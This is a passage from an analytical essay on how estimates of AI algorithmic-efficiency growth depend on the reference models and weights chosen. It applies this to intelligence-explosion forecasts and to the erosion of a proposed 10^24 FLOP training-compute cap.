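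The lower figure is sensibly cautious, but the projection has another problem. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the factor of 10¹⁰ with the number of AI instances that developers could run, which depends on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Training efficiency can even fall while inference efficiency improves, because developers often train small models for longer so that they need less compute to run. Genewein and colleagues cite separate evidence that inference efficiency for open models also improves about 3× a year, so the illustration still holds, but only because the two rates happen to agree.

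### Four estimates in one average

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is the most open about mixing references. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no growth in compute or human staff. One of the two conditions for this is that efficiency more than doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. To test it, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff (0.86 in natural-log units). A ratio above one meets the condition.

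The relevant efficiency is the amount of work AI systems do per unit of inference compute. There is little evidence on this, so Tadepalli averages one inference estimate with three training estimates. The last column of the table below shows the ratio each estimate would give alone.

| Estimate | Yearly growth (log units) | As a factor | Weight | Ratio on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices at a fixed score, open models | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 | 1.36 |
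| Pretraining compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Part of pretraining gains that doesn't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5× | | 1.07 |

The average barely meets the condition. With equal weights, the ratio would be 0.92 and the condition would fail. The weights therefore strongly affect the paper's main result, that both conditions hold in 49% of simulations.

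The fourth estimate, which is unlike the others, comes from the first version of the LSTM and Transformer experiments. Removing the 2,700-fold part that depends on scale from the total gain of 6,930-fold leaves a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or 0.09 a year in log units. But a gain that grows with scale remains when compute is constant, though it stops growing. Forethought's 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP is 0.63 a year, and using that instead of 0.09 would raise the ratio to 1.17. However, nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so 0.09 could still be the better guide to a period without another invention of that size.

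The stated uncertainty also doesn't reflect how much the four estimates differ, because Tadepalli sets the spread of their average from the uncertainty within each one. The 95% interval is 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year. The fourth estimate lies outside it, as does Ho's best guess of 10×. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. A wider interval would probably raise that share.

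### Which reference suits which question

Suppose a government wants to know how soon a small company could train a model as good as today's best. The right measure is the catch-up rate at a fixed score, including distilled models, because the small company can use them too. The median estimates are 10× a year on the Rosetta Stone index and 16× in Scher's data. If the government used a rate that leaves out distillation, it would predict too late a date for the small company's model.

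A commenter on Scher's post argued that training compute used to be a good proxy for what people pay to get a result, but that reasoning models move much of the cost to inference. The commenter accepted that this would hardly matter for a catastrophic task that was cheap to run. Running costs do matter for economically useful work near the frontier, so a forecast of when a capability becomes affordable should include both training and inference costs.

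How fast the frontier would advance with constant compute is a different question, and it calls for a recent reference at the scale developers actually use. Let the current recipe have slope *k* and intercept *b*, and let next year's have *k*′ and *b*′. At a fixed amount of compute *F*, the score rises by

$$\Delta S=(b'-b)+(k'-k)\ln F$$

If the slopes are equal, comparing small models is enough. Otherwise, results from 10¹⁸ FLOP can be badly wrong at 10²⁶ FLOP. An LSTM reference is even worse because its multipliers grow with compute.

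The answer is also in index points, so a forecaster who only wants to know how much better models would get can skip the conversion to compute. Ho and colleagues' estimate for constant compute is about 0.3 points a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. It rests on old Llama slopes and on years when compute was growing, so it is provisional until someone compares successive recipes at the same large scale. Even that comparison would measure only past progress, and progress at today's scale could be faster or slower than at earlier scales if, as Forethought suggests, larger training runs make new sets of useful methods available.

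A long historical series needs a reference that stays fixed, or a chain whose links all use the same score. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues fixes a reference year, *Y*₀. A model from year *Y* with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data has the effective amounts

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

where α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so the compute for the same effective amounts falls by a factor of exp(α′ + β′) each year. *Y*₀ is absent from this factor, and any reference year gives the same growth rate. That is true only because the equation uses the same scaling exponents for every year.

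Joining published growth rates end to end does not produce a consistent series. The rates of 3× a year for 2012 to 2023, 6× for 2023 to 2025 and Scher's 16× use different references and track different models, so the increase does not show that progress is speeding up, although it may be. Scher makes a similar point about his own change of mind. He says his earlier belief in 3× was based on pretraining alone, so he should have known it was too low for catch-up.

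Extending a recent rate backwards is no safer. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are, and suspects that better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference.

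### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

Barnett builds on a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. According to Forethought, the proposal would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the limit stays fixed while training recipes improve, a run at the limit becomes equivalent to an increasingly large run with the original recipe.

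The table shows the effect after three years. The third column gives the limit that would be as strict as the original. The last column shows how long, at each rate, the cap would keep models from reaching the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| Yearly gain | A 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years, in original-recipe FLOP | Equally strict limit after three years | Time until DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score fits under the cap |
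|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 15 months |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 9 months |
| 60× | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 months |

The last row is not credible over three years. It implies that a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP after three years of progress, which a single H100 chip can perform in a few hours. A growth rate can be right for one year at one score and still be useless for compounding. Scher expected 20× overall, and only for the following year.

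Which row to use depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. A catch-up rate is appropriate for capabilities that larger models had before the cap took effect, because developers can still distil from those models. A rate of 6× or less is more plausible for capabilities beyond any existing model, because developers have nothing to distil from. The cap would therefore weaken quickly until small models matched the pre-cap frontier, and more slowly afterwards.

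Forethought argues that a compute cap could remain effective for longer than the 3× figure implies. If most past gains came from methods that save more compute at larger scales, part of the measured progress depended on developers scaling up, which a cap would stop. By Forethought's figures, efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁵ at the first rate, but less than 7 × 10²⁴ at the second. Forethought concludes that governments would have less need to ban or monitor research into better algorithms, a measure that the proposal itself calls controversial.

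The same reasoning counts against the opposite policy, which lets compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a plan under which the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. At larger scales, a scale-dependent method has such an obvious advantage that even a clumsy version beats the old method, and researchers could hardly avoid finding it.

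The argument for the cap gives a reason to expect slower erosion, but a government shouldn't depend on it. The 13-month figure is for pretraining loss at a millionth of the capped compute, and it is almost entirely due to one invention. Ho attributes the gains in the year to early 2026 more to better data than to scale, and developers could keep improving data under a cap.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is an example of rapid progress below the limit. It was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP but beat an older model that had used 11 times as much compute. Larger models may have helped to train it, which a cap would eventually make harder, but existing models would remain available for some time. A cap would also give researchers a strong reason to search for methods that work well at 10²⁴ FLOP, because larger runs would be illegal. And a training limit doesn't restrict the compute that people spend on running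 a model, which Barnett treats as a separate way for dangerous capabilities to emerge.

Underestimating how fast algorithmic progress erodes the limit is worse than overestimating it. A government that overestimates the rate can raise the limit again, but one that underestimates it can't withdraw methods that everyone already knows. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. It would be better to set the limit for a fast rate and revise it regularly, using the new models that reach each of several fixed scores with the least training compute, than to write 3× a year into an agreement.

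### What an estimate should report

Writers who cite a growth rate can include a short description of how it was estimated. "6× a year (average Llama slope, highest-scoring models, no distilled models)" takes up little more space than "6× a year" and would prevent most of the confusion above. The original publication should give more detail, as in this entry for Ho and colleagues' estimate.

| Item | Entry |
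|---|---|
| Reference | Average of LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 |
| Slope and its uncertainty | 0.168 points per unit of log compute; 0.12 to 0.20 across families; error within each family not included |
| Score at which the multiplier applies | Any score, by assumption; since mid-2024 the frontier has been above all the reference models |
| Models tracked | Highest-scoring models at release, without distilled models |
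| Result under a second reference | 4× with LLaMA 2 alone, 20× with LLaMA 3.1 alone |

The score matters most for a single model's multiplier, because references with different slopes give the same compute estimate at only one score. Readers can also use it to check whether the reference family ever reached that score or the analyst had to extend the line. For a growth rate, the publication should also report the yearly rise in scores and the yearly growth in physical compute, so that anyone who prefers another slope can redo the conversion in one step.

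The second reference should be one that could plausibly give a different answer, such as a newer family or another developer's. Two old Llama families with nearly the same slope will give similar results whether or not that slope is right for current recipes. If the results differ, the publication should report both in its headline, because people who quote the estimate are unlikely to check an appendix for the second.
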